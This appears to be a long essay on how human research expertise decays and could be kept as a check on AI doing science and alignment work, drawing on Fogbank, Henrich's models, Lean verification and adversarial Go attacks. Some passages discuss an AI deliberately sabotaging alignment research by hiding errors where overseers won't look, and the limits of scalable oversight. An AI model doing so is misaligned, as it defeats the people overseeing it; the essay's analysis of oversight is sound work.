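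Much of their evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. When it opened in 1943, physicists already had the basic idea of an atomic bomb. A year earlier, its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, had thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. The physicists had expected the army or navy to supply a gun that would fire one piece of uranium into another, but no suitable gun existed. Plutonium from reactors then behaved differently from the tiny samples they had tested, so they had to abandon their plutonium gun for a design that squeezed the metal with explosives. They used more than 20,000 explosive castings in test implosions over 18 months.

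Reinventing the bomb should be easier than inventing it was. MacKenzie gives three reasons in *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the article. Designers would know from the start that the task was possible, which spared later programmes much doubt and let the Soviet Union concentrate on plutonium at first. Designers could also borrow skills from related work, such as running nuclear power stations and shaping explosive charges for anti-tank weapons. Finally, they might accept a cruder bomb. Still, MacKenzie expects that after a long enough gap, reinvention would take considerable effort, even for people with detailed records of the original work.

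Nobody has tested this prediction, because no country has stopped for two generations. But American nuclear weapons designers stopped testing for three years from 1958, and some senior staff left near the end of that period. Those who remained came to use and trust computer simulations more. One designer recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons, which cast doubt on much of the stockpile.

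The designers could still run the simulations, but they had become worse at judging when to doubt them. They discovered this only because they could set off a bomb and compare the result with the simulation. This is a close historical parallel to failing the judgement test without noticing. But the evidence is partly what a few designers remembered decades later, and MacKenzie doesn't establish that the senior staff would have caught the error if they had stayed.

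### What it took to make Fogbank again

The United States lost the ability to make a material code-named Fogbank, which it needs for the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the recovery. Workers had made Fogbank in the 1980s, and their factory closed in the 1990s. By 2000, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was preparing to refurbish the warhead, almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had left or retired. They had kept few records, and most of their equipment was gone, but a pilot plant that could make small quantities survived.

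The NNSA planned to build a new factory and spend two years there relearning how to make Fogbank before the first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007. The factory opened about a year late. The agency also stopped using the pilot plant in 2003 to save money for other programmes, but resumed the work in 2004 and learned that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality. In March 2007 it found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished a year late, in September 2008.

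The trouble cost $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing a substitute material, and $24 million to keeping the plant that assembles the warheads on standby.

Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2009) later explained that Fogbank depended on an impurity in one of its ingredients, and that the modern purification process removed it. The original makers hadn't known that they needed the impurity, so even a perfect record of what they knew would have left it out. The new team could find it only by making batches and investigating why they failed.

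GAO blames poor management more than lost knowledge, and notes that the delay in opening the factory was about as long as the delay to the warhead. If the agency had opened the factory on time and kept using the pilot plant, it might have relearned the process without missing its deadline. But the $69 million doesn't include the cost of building the factory, and the agency had begun relearning the process seven years before the deadline.

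Overconfidence made the delay worse. In 2000 the NNSA considered developing a substitute for Fogbank but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was sure it could do so again. It had already found, in a review of an earlier warhead programme, that such assumptions are often wrong.

### The US Navy returns to the stars

Celestial navigation was much easier to bring back. A navigator measures the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant and calculates the ship's position from tables. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the US Navy's officer training programme at universities stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2000 and the Naval Academy stopped in 2006. Satellites had made it seem unnecessary, but they can fail, and an Academy instructor quoted by The Blaze (2015) said "there's no backup". The navy had also begun to worry about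 cyberattacks.

The navy resumed training ships' navigators in celestial navigation in 2011, and the Naval Academy started teaching it again in the summer of 2015. New officers had gone untaught for about ten years, but little else had been lost. The Academy could still use a standard textbook, along with the almanac and volumes of tables that midshipmen once dreaded, according to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. Older officers remembered the method, and merchant officers and yacht sailors had kept using it.

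The Academy added only three hours of celestial navigation to an existing course, though nearly 600 midshipmen a year also encounter it on summer cruises. The navy's school for officers in Newport offers 26 hours of lessons and sextant practice, and Ocean Navigator calls the subject a "stepchild" at the Academy by comparison. None of these accounts mentions a test of whether the new officers could find their position in an emergency, so they are evidence that the navy resumed the teaching, but not that officers regained the skill.

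The navy had a full written method for celestial navigation, people who could teach it, and satellite receivers that let students quickly check their answers. The team that remade Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, lacked good instructions and experienced teachers, but succeeded by using a pilot plant and testing each batch. Research taste would be harder to recover than either skill, because feedback is slow and nobody has written down a reliable method for choosing questions.

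### Why a field may recover more slowly than it declines

A simple model illustrates how long recovery might take. The figures are invented and don't describe any real field.

Suppose a field has 1,000 experts with careers of 30 years on average. If one in 30 leaves each year, the field needs about 33 new experts a year to stay the same size. Now suppose that only 30% as many arrive, or ten a year. After *t* years the number of experts is

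300 + 700 × e^(−*t*/30)

The field has about 800 experts after ten years and 560 after 30, and eventually settles at 300. These figures depend on the assumption that a constant proportion of experts leaves each year. If instead everyone stayed for exactly 30 years and their ages were evenly spread, the field would have about 770 experts after ten years but only 300 after 30.

In either version most of the experts remain after a decade, so a field that changes course early has plenty of teachers. But its researchers may not notice the problem in time, because if training takes eight years, a collapse in recruitment doesn't affect the number of experts until eight years later.

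Training time also delays recovery. Suppose the field shrinks from 800 experts to 560 over 20 years and then decides to rebuild. The table shows how long it would take to return to 800.

| How the field rebuilds | Years to return to 800 experts |
|---|---|
| 33 recruits a year, who become experts at once | 24 |
| 33 recruits a year, who need eight years of training | 36 |
| As many recruits as mentors can take, with one expert in three training someone at any time | about 80 |
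| As many recruits as mentors can take, with every expert training someone at any time | about 15 |

If training takes eight years, the field shrinks to fewer than 500 experts before the first new recruits qualify. A shortage of mentors is worse because it compounds, since fewer experts can train fewer successors. In the third row, the field can take on only about 23 trainees in the first year, so it would need a very long time to return to its old size. If only one expert in four trained anyone at a time, the field would keep shrinking however many people wanted to join, because each expert would train less than one replacement over a career.

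Recovery can also be faster than decline, as the last row shows. But the field would have to start by training about 70 people a year, seven times as many as during the decline, and all its experts would have to teach. It would also need funding and enough capable people who wanted a career in a field that had been shrinking for 30 years. The shortage of mentors would be less severe if supervisors could each train several students at once, but a field that had lost its best teachers first would do worse than the model predicts.

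### Does a skill need a minimum number of learners?

The stock model counts experts as if each generation were as skilled as the last. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that in a small community, even the best people in each generation may be less skilled than the best before them. His main example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that its people later stopped making bone tools and catching fish. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich argued that they lost these skills because too few people were learning them.

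In Henrich's model every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most of them fall short, but a few may do better through talent or a lucky mistake, and the next generation copies the best of these. With more learners, the best one is likely to be better. The average skill of the community changes in each generation by

−α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Here α is how much skill a typical learner loses in copying, β is how widely learners' results vary, *N* is the number of learners, and ε is a mathematical constant of about 0.577. Skill holds steady when the expression equals zero, which gives a minimum number of learners:

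*N** = exp(α/β − ε)

If α is seven times β, the threshold is about 616 learners. With 1,000 learners, average skill would rise by about 0.5β per generation, and with 300 it would fall by about 0.7β. If the skill is slightly harder to copy, with α eight times β, the threshold rises to about 1,674. A shrinking community would therefore lose its hardest skills first and could keep the simple ones indefinitely.

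Dwight Read replied in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the Tasmanians' simple tools suited the conditions they lived in. He thought the risks of getting food in an environment explained the complexity of people's tools better than population size did. If he is right, the Tasmanians may have given up some skills because they no longer needed them, much as accountants gave up adding columns by hand.

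In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that Henrich's model and a later one link population size to skill only under implausible conditions. In particular, people in small societies learn many skills from their parents, who are seldom the most skilled in the community. Vaesen and colleagues also found that the models' predictions conflict with evidence from archaeology and from studies of living hunter-gatherers.

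Researchers resemble Henrich's learners more than hunter-gatherers do, because ambitious students compete to work with the best people in their field. Researchers can also read papers and rerun old experiments, which should reduce the skill they lose in copying. Nobody has measured α or β for a research skill. Some mathematical specialities survive with about a dozen experts, so a threshold of several hundred can't apply to every speciality. But those experts also draw on the skills of a much larger profession.

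### An economic model of knowledge collapse

A community can also lose knowledge without losing any members if its members stop making the effort to learn. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI could cause this. A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular patient. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about the patient and also adds slightly to general medical knowledge. The doctor benefits from knowing more about the patient, but the addition to general knowledge mostly benefits other people.

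In the basic version of the model, AI tells the doctor about the patient but produces no general knowledge. Doctors then have less reason to work through cases themselves. This is a sensible choice for each of them, but together they add less to the shared stock of knowledge, which is always going out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. The model measures the stock by its precision *X*, which changes from one generation to the next as follows:

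1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *λIe*) + *Σ*²

*e* is each person's effort, *I* is the number of people who share what they learn, *λ* is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and *Σ*² is how fast the world changes.

A downward spiral becomes possible if we also assume that knowledge of a particular case is useless without general knowledge. For example, knowing about a patient doesn't help a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. When general knowledge shrinks, people gain less from learning about particular cases, so they make even less effort.

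Whether the spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%. In this model the critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward makes people cut their effort by about a third. Maintaining a small stock *X* takes effort proportional to *X*², but people choose effort proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, effort therefore falls faster than the amount needed as the stock shrinks, and the remaining knowledge disappears.

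| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI | What happens to general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any | Settles above zero, at a lower level the more accurate the AI |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Survives if the stock starts high enough, otherwise falls to zero |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Falls to zero from any starting point |

An elasticity below 4 is only partly reassuring. People make better decisions as AI becomes more accurate, but beyond some point the damage to shared knowledge outweighs that gain. With almost perfect AI, the stock of shared knowledge falls to almost nothing.

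Acemoglu and colleagues find that pooling what people learn always helps. When more people share their results, the same effort adds more to the stock of knowledge, and society can tolerate more accurate AI. In large communities, however, the tolerable accuracy rises slowly, with the logarithm of the number of people sharing. Professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, can also keep people learning when they have little incentive to.

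A more drastic remedy is to make the AI's advice less accurate on purpose. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, to let people rebuild the stock of human knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this politically infeasible. It would mean persuading patients and doctors to accept worse diagnoses today to preserve knowledge that might otherwise disappear decades later.

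Kallel and El Louadi's more important objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. They propose measuring it as the response of effort to AI's accuracy, but the critical value of 4 applies to the response of effort to its reward. Researchers would have to estimate the response to reward to find out whether a field is at risk of the trap.

The existing evidence is suggestive at best. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and others, which found that questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped producing shared knowledge, moved the same reasoning to private chats and company documents, or used the time they saved to solve harder problems and share those results instead. If people generally did the last of these,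 the mechanism behind the collapse would fail.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. In each period an identical group of people makes a single decision about effort, so there are no older experts to keep up a skill and teach it. Robbins argues that adding overlapping generations would change the model's stability results. That seems plausible, since experts who keep teaching could preserve a field's skills while newcomers have little incentive to learn. But this would work only until those experts retire, unless they find successors.

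Ide (2025), as Acemoglu and colleagues describe it, models apprenticeship in companies that can automate entry-level tasks. The companies gain at first, but long-term growth can suffer because beginners no longer pick up tacit knowledge by working alongside experts. Unlike the doctors in the first model, these beginners may be eager to learn but have no opportunity.

The assumption that AI produces no general knowledge no longer fits mathematics, where AI settles famous conjectures. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that generates some of its own knowledge, and find that a collapse then leaves some knowledge rather than none. That would limit the damage to society's decisions, but it wouldn't preserve human research capacity, since AI could keep proving new theorems while fewer and fewer people understood them.

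Academics also have more incentive than doctors to add to shared knowledge, because their careers depend on it, while a doctor's income depends mostly on treating patients. Academics therefore already capture some of the benefit that the model's doctors give away, which makes collapse less likely as long as people can still earn credit for discoveries. Many young mathematicians fear that they soon won't be able to earn that credit.

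### What would a point of no return be?

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a point of no return is a level of knowledge below which people no longer find it worthwhile to maintain what is left. More accurate AI raises this level. A better AI could therefore put a field below it even if the field's experts had forgotten nothing, and the decline that followed might look like an ordinary slow year.

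Henrich's model has a different threshold, the number of learners a community needs to replace its best people. In the stock model, a field crosses the threshold when its experts train too few successors. Crossing any of these thresholds would start a self-reinforcing decline, but people could still reverse it by attracting more learners, paying experts to teach or limiting the AI. "No return" means the field won't recover if everyone carries on as before.

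Most scientific knowledge is unlikely to be lost permanently, because later researchers could still study nature and would know what earlier ones had achieved. The practical danger is that people will need the expertise before they can rebuild it. The NNSA took about eight years to get from identifying its Fogbank problem to finishing a warhead, and it had that long because the old warheads still worked. A company that discovered a fault in an AI system doing its alignment research might have only weeks to recover the expertise it needed.

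### Would AI tutors and complete records help?

People who lose expertise in future may have much better records than the Fogbank team. An AI agent can log every command it runs and every result, including the failures that human researchers rarely publish. A log that included a chemical analysis of every ingredient might have exposed Fogbank's impurity within days. But someone would have had to think of doing that analysis, and the original makers had no reason to suspect that the impurity mattered.

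Records are also useful only to people who can understand them. The Riemann proof is complete, but so far hardly anyone can explain it. Logs of AI research would show what the AI did but not how an experienced researcher would have judged it, so they would be a poor substitute for the research taste of people who had stopped practising. Recording the reasons experts give for accepting or rejecting a project would help more, but would miss whatever they can't put into words.

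AI tutors could make an even bigger difference, because they don't retire and can teach any number of people. In the stock model, the number of mentors would no longer limit recruitment if AI tutors were good enough. Trials suggest that they can teach established material well, so a field might need its few remaining experts only for the parts of training that AI can't provide.

Judging when to give up on an idea may be one of those parts. Bisht and colleagues describe an experiment by Ding and Li (2025) in which language models made simulated discoveries. The models could extend known results, but they consistently missed anomalies that should have led them to abandon a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues think this is because published papers leave out most of the researchers' false starts. Newer models may do better, particularly if they learn from complete research logs.

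An AI tutor's limitations matter most when people want to regain expertise because they no longer trust the AI. Suppose alignment researchers suspect that a system designs poor safety evaluations, but they have forgotten how to design good ones. If the same system teaches them, they may learn its blind spots and approve evaluations that have the same flaws. Even an honest tutor passes on its mistakes, and a student who has never known the subject can't tell which lessons are wrong.

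A second AI from another company would help only if it made different mistakes. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that the models' answers converged. They also cite work by Cloud and others, in which a model picked up another model's tendencies by training only on number sequences the other had generated, though no single sequence revealed those tendencies. The effect seems to depend on both models sharing the same base model, so it is mainly a reason to distrust a tutor closely related to the system under suspicion.

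Theory also offers some support for keeping tutors that learned from different sources. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modelled AI systems that gather what people know and feed it back to them. In their model, people learned less about at least one aspect of the world when one global system replaced several specialised ones.

People can safely learn from a tutor they don't trust if they can check its lessons some other way. A midshipman can compare a position worked out from the stars with a GPS reading, and a mathematics student can check a proof with software such as Lean. Alignment researchers have few such checks, so they would need some teachers, or at least some records, independent of the AI system they distrust.

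## How much human expertise does correcting a stronger AI require?

Anyone who suspects a problem with an AI's research project can stop it, but repairing the project requires finding out what is wrong, and redirecting it requires knowing what would be better. The Boeing 747 pilots with faulty instruments nearly always noticed that something was wrong but often couldn't work out what, and researchers in that position could stop an AI's work but not repair it.

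### Why people might need a lot of expertise

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI may have to do much of the work of making AI safe, because people alone could be too slow. For that to go well, somebody has to tell good research from bad. He thinks this is easiest in "number-go-up" research, where a score measures success. It is harder in ordinary experimental science, though researchers broadly agree on how to judge an experiment. It is hardest in conceptual research, such as working out how a future system might deceive its makers, because even experts disagree about which arguments are good.

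People can judge an AI's research by reading it, or by examining how the AI was trained and how it behaves elsewhere. Carlsmith worries that both methods could fail, and treats deliberate sabotage as a separate danger. An AI that wanted to mislead people would put its errors where people were least likely to look, while honest mistakes can turn up anywhere. He still thinks there is a real chance of success, partly because AI can first help with experiments that people know how to judge.

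A company could have other AIs do the checking, but they may share the faults of the AI they check. Bisht and colleagues point out that when one model acts as both researcher and critic, the critic can only choose among ideas the model was already likely to produce. They cite a 2026 study of AI agents on scientific tasks, by Ríos-García and others, in which the choice of underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the arrangement of agents and tools around it accounted for 1.5%.

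Human experts share faults too. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a crystal that the accepted theory ruled out. Bisht and colleagues think an AI model would probably have dismissed the observation, but many of Shechtman's colleagues also dismissed it for years. He later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Human checkers are most useful when they make different mistakes from the AI, and a field whose members have all learned from the same AI may have lost that advantage.

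Other writers worry about people losing control of society rather than missing errors in research. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces people in those roles, institutions will have less reason to do what people want, even if no AI turns against anyone. The same reasoning applies to an AI company, which has to listen to its safety researchers partly because it can't easily do without them.

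Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the term "enfeeblement" for the loss of human ability through dependence on machines. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching what keeps civilisation going. They had to, because knowledge in books is useless until somebody learns it. Once machines can use that knowledge on their own, each person may reasonably decide that years of study aren't worth the effort, and humanity then loses its independence. Russell expects this to be very hard to reverse, and models of how fields lose expertise partly explain why. He thinks the remedy is mainly cultural, since people would have to want to stay capable.

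In *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) describe how this could happen in science. Researchers who no longer learn the basics can't spot technical errors, so they have to rely on AI to review papers as well as write them. Salatino and colleagues say they deliberately exaggerated the risks, and they don't measure how far this has gone.

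### Why a little expertise might be enough

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, including in alignment research. If so, people could fall some way behind AI as researchers and still check its work.

Some mathematical results can be checked with much less expertise than it takes to find them. One example is Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a function in three dimensions. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant equals −2 everywhere for this function, so the conjecture implies that the function is reversible. But the function sends several different inputs to the same output, so it isn't reversible. A good undergraduate could confirm both facts by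 calculation, although mathematicians had failed to find such a function since 1939.

Longer proofs take more work. After an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, the mathematician Will Sawin spent a weekend thinking about its proof and then decided to write up an improved version, he told Gizmodo (*An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*). He needed much less time than finding the proof himself would have taken, but he could work that quickly because he was already an expert.

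Computers can take over much of this checking. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its agents reached their solution after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of that theorem in about 11 days. The proof has no gaps and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, so readers don't need to trust Claude.

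Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that once programmers have correctly stated what a program should do, it hardly matters what the proof looks like, as long as there is one. Proofs used to take too much work for most software. The team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the program. If AI writes the proofs, people can concentrate on stating what the program should do.

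Societies have also given up many skills without regretting it. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. Calculators took over much of arithmetic, and few people mind. However, people knew exactly what a calculator was supposed to do before they came to depend on it, and they could check one calculator against another. There is no comparably exact specification of what an AI should do when it chooses research questions.

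Sometimes people can test a result without understanding it. Salatino and colleagues ask whether we would accept a cure for cancer that nobody could explain, if it worked in trials. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms researchers don't fully understand, such as modafinil, which keeps people awake. But someone who knows the disease still has to decide what a trial should measure and how long it should last, because a six-month trial won't detect harm that appears after five years.

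The last argument for letting AI direct research is that its better choice of questions might prevent more harm than human checks on its answers. For example, an AI might investigate a dangerous flaw years before human researchers thought of it. OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher depends partly on this hope. Carlsmith is also somewhat sympathetic to it, since he thinks people may not solve alignment in time without AI's help.

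### What a machine-checked proof leaves unchecked

Lean is close to an ideal checker, so its limits are a good test of how much expertise people need. AI agents have proved good at finding flaws in Lean's kernel, the part that verifies proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes how Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels. Claude, heavily supervised by a human expert, wrote one of them and proved it consistent. The developers then had AI translate that kernel into another programming language, because the two languages are unlikely to share the same hidden bug.

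AI therefore helped build the checker that people use to check AI. Lean's original kernel also verified the proof that the new kernel is consistent. But a user can run all the kernels with one command, and the developers deliberately chose ones that would probably fail in different ways, so getting an invalid proof past all of them would be much harder than getting it past one.

Even a flawless kernel can't verify that the code proves the theorem people care about. About 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that people need to run some tests before relying on AI-written code, and that in many cases nobody has done so systematically. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the post's finding that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have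 code that doesn't state the paper's main result.

The code accompanying a paper often proves an intermediate result rather than the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader needs some algebra to notice the difference, but far less than they would need to prove either result.

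The code can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the one people read. In a school-level example at the start of *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). ChatGPT turned this into a Lean proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof, so the theorem is true, but the original proof is still wrong.

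Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. At one step, the written paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. They don't say the written step is wrong, and they accept that Lean has verified the final theorem. But mathematicians will learn from the written proof, and Lean hasn't verified this part of it.

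They told ChatGPT which step they suspected and asked it to compare that step with the code. It found the discrepancy in under four minutes. It is encouraging that AI can do the searching once experts suspect a step, but people without their expertise might not have known where to look.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text. This is a worst-case result, so AI could still translate most real papers well.

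Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is new or interesting. A person or a program has to compare the theorem with earlier work to find out whether it is new.

Most of the difficulty in alignment research is in the parts that people, not Lean, have to check, such as whether test scenarios resemble real use closely enough for the results to be informative.

AI results may also become harder to interpret. The best theory that Prystawski and colleagues' system found for how people judge coin flips has 17 parameters for the whole group and another six for each participant. The most complex published theory they compared it with has seven in total. They found that much of this complexity is necessary to fit the data, so asking the AI for a simpler theory would mean accepting worse predictions.

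### The three withdrawn manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts because of a single sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem, and few people in the world could referee a paper on that subject.

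It isn't clear whether a person or an AI found the error. The Hodge manuscript was dated 18 September, so the error seems to have gone unnoticed inside OpenAI for nearly three weeks, then been found less than a day after the manuscript became public. That suggests an outside reader may have noticed it, but OpenAI could also have been running further checks. If a human expert caught an error that OpenAI's AI had missed, that would be direct evidence for keeping such experts.

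None of the three manuscripts came with Lean code. Lean should catch a wrong sign that breaks an argument, so better use of machine checking might have prevented this without human experts. Human readers would still be useful for the roughly 55% of papers that haven't been formalised, at least until AI formalises them too.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, as 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected theorem statements, and one only updated a citation. In total, OpenAI changed or withdrew 17 of the 722 papers, or 2.4%, within days. This isn't a reliable error rate, because nobody could have read most of the papers properly by then. Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

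### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go engine

The most encouraging case for human correction comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. It let KataGo build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save, and lost the whole group.

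Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the program's games and learned to do the same himself. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. The same trick worked against other leading engines. Pelrine said a human player would easily have noticed the danger to the ring.

Professionals had studied with KataGo for about three years without discovering this weakness, because such rings rarely arise in normal play. People who decided to look for weaknesses built a program that found it, and they then understood the weakness well enough to use it themselves. People far weaker than an AI can therefore still expose its mistakes if they have the right tools.

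Fixing the mistake was harder. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, tested three defenses for Go engines against such attacks, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

Go also made the discovery easier than it would be in research. The attacking program could play an enormous number of games, and the rules showed which ones it had won. A program searching for flaws in an AI's safety evaluations would need an equally clear sign of success, and people would have to supply it. Pelrine also knew Go very well. He was much weaker than KataGo, but he could see at once why the ring was in danger, whereas a beginner might have needed time to work it out.

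### What is a human reserve worth?

A human reserve is a group of people who stay able to do or judge research without relying on the AI they are checking. A simple formula gives its value:

Value = *p* × *q* × *H* − *C*

Here *p* is the chance of a serious error that AI checks miss, *q* is the chance that people catch it in time, *H* is the harm they would then prevent, and *C* is the cost of the reserve. The table shows the calculation for one year with two sets of invented numbers.

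| | Search for a battery material | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error that AI checks miss (*p*) | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that people catch it (*q*) | 50% | 10% |
| Harm averted (*H*) | $20 million | $1 trillion |
| Cost (*C*) | $2 million | $100 million |
| Value of the reserve | −$1.5 million | +$1.9 billion |

In the battery search, people catch half of the errors that AI checks miss, but the reserve isn't worth its cost because a failed material wastes only some laboratory time. People catch only one in ten such errors in alignment research, yet the reserve's net benefit is still 19 times its cost. This result depends heavily on *H*, so assuming a large enough disaster can justify almost any reserve.

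A more useful figure is therefore the smallest *q* at which the reserve would still be worthwhile. In the alignment example this is 0.5%, so people would need to catch at least one in every 200 serious errors that AI checks miss. Even this low rate could be hard to reach, because AI checkers have already removed the errors they could detect, and the rest are harder to find than most.

The chance of catching an error also falls as AI pulls further ahead. To illustrate, suppose finding an AI's error is like beating it at chess, so that *q* follows the formula for Elo ratings. The other numbers are the same as in the alignment example.

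| AI's lead in Elo points | Chance that people catch the error | Value of the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $9.9 billion |
| 200 | 24% | $4.7 billion |
| 400 | 9% | $1.7 billion |
| 800 | 1% | $0.1 billion |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | −$0.08 billion |

The reserve stops being worth keeping once AI leads people by about 920 rating points. For comparison, Stockfish leads Magnus Carlsen by about 700. On these assumptions, a reserve is most valuable while AI is only moderately better than people, and maintaining people's skills helps because it slows the growth of the gap.

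The comparison with chess may be about right for an AI that is trying to hide its mistakes, but it is too pessimistic for honest mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models overseeing stronger ones. With a gap of 400 Elo points, it estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate, but only about 10% of the time when the overseer had to find malicious code. How quickly *q* falls therefore depends on the task, and nobody has measured it for human experts checking alignment research.

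As AI improves, its checks may miss fewer errors, which reduces *p*. But people will probably trust it with more important decisions, which raises *H*. The cost should include false alarms as well as salaries. Reviewers who rejected half of all AI research at random would catch half of the serious errors but also throw away half of the good work.

The formula also helps assess the argument that AI could prevent more harm by choosing better research questions than people could prevent by checking its work. In the alignment example, the reserve reduces the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points (2% × 10%). If letting AI choose the questions reduced it by one percentage point, the benefit would be five times as large. A company could do both unless people have to keep choosing questions themselves to stay good at judging them, which nobody has tested.

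### Is human understanding worth keeping for its own sake?

Some people would want to preserve human research even if it never caught an error. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested that Alpöge try the Jacobian conjecture, told Fortune (2026) that one could check the counterexample but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about it. The day after OpenAI's October release, a group of professional mathematicians called the Human Mathematics Association urged colleagues to stop working with the company and return to a science centred on human understanding. Terence Tao shared the statement, according to 金融界.

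*Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a very short story by Ted Chiang that Nature published in 2000, imagines a world where this question has become urgent. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that last received a submission of original research 25 years earlier. Gene therapy has produced "metahumans", who are so much more intelligent than other people that they now make all the discoveries. They share their findings through a technology that ordinary humans can't use. Human scientists spend their careers interpreting the little that metahumans translate for them, or taking apart metahuman inventions to see how they work.

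The editor defends this work partly because it still adds to what humans know. Humans might also notice uses for a discovery that metahumans have overlooked, because metahumans don't share all their concerns. This second reason resembles the case for keeping people involved in research direction, since people may know better than a superior intelligence what they need. The editor ends by reminding readers that the people who made metahumans possible were no smarter than the readers themselves.

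The main objection to valuing understanding for its own sake is that it could mean forgoing benefits such as medical cures. Salatino and colleagues mention people who would rather keep the joy of doing science than find a cure for cancer, and someone with cancer could reasonably disagree. But few people have to choose, because AI can search for the cure while people go on studying biology, provided that somebody pays for them to do so.

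People can also understand something without being the first to discover it. If understanding is what matters, AI could greatly increase it by making discoveries and helping to explain them to people. That wouldn't satisfy those who value discovery itself, such as the young mathematicians who said they would leave if their main work became digesting proofs.

A society can value understanding and still be unable to correct AI. It could have thousands of people who study number theory for pleasure but nobody who can tell whether a safety evaluation measures the right thing.

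## What could keep human research capacity alive, and at what cost?

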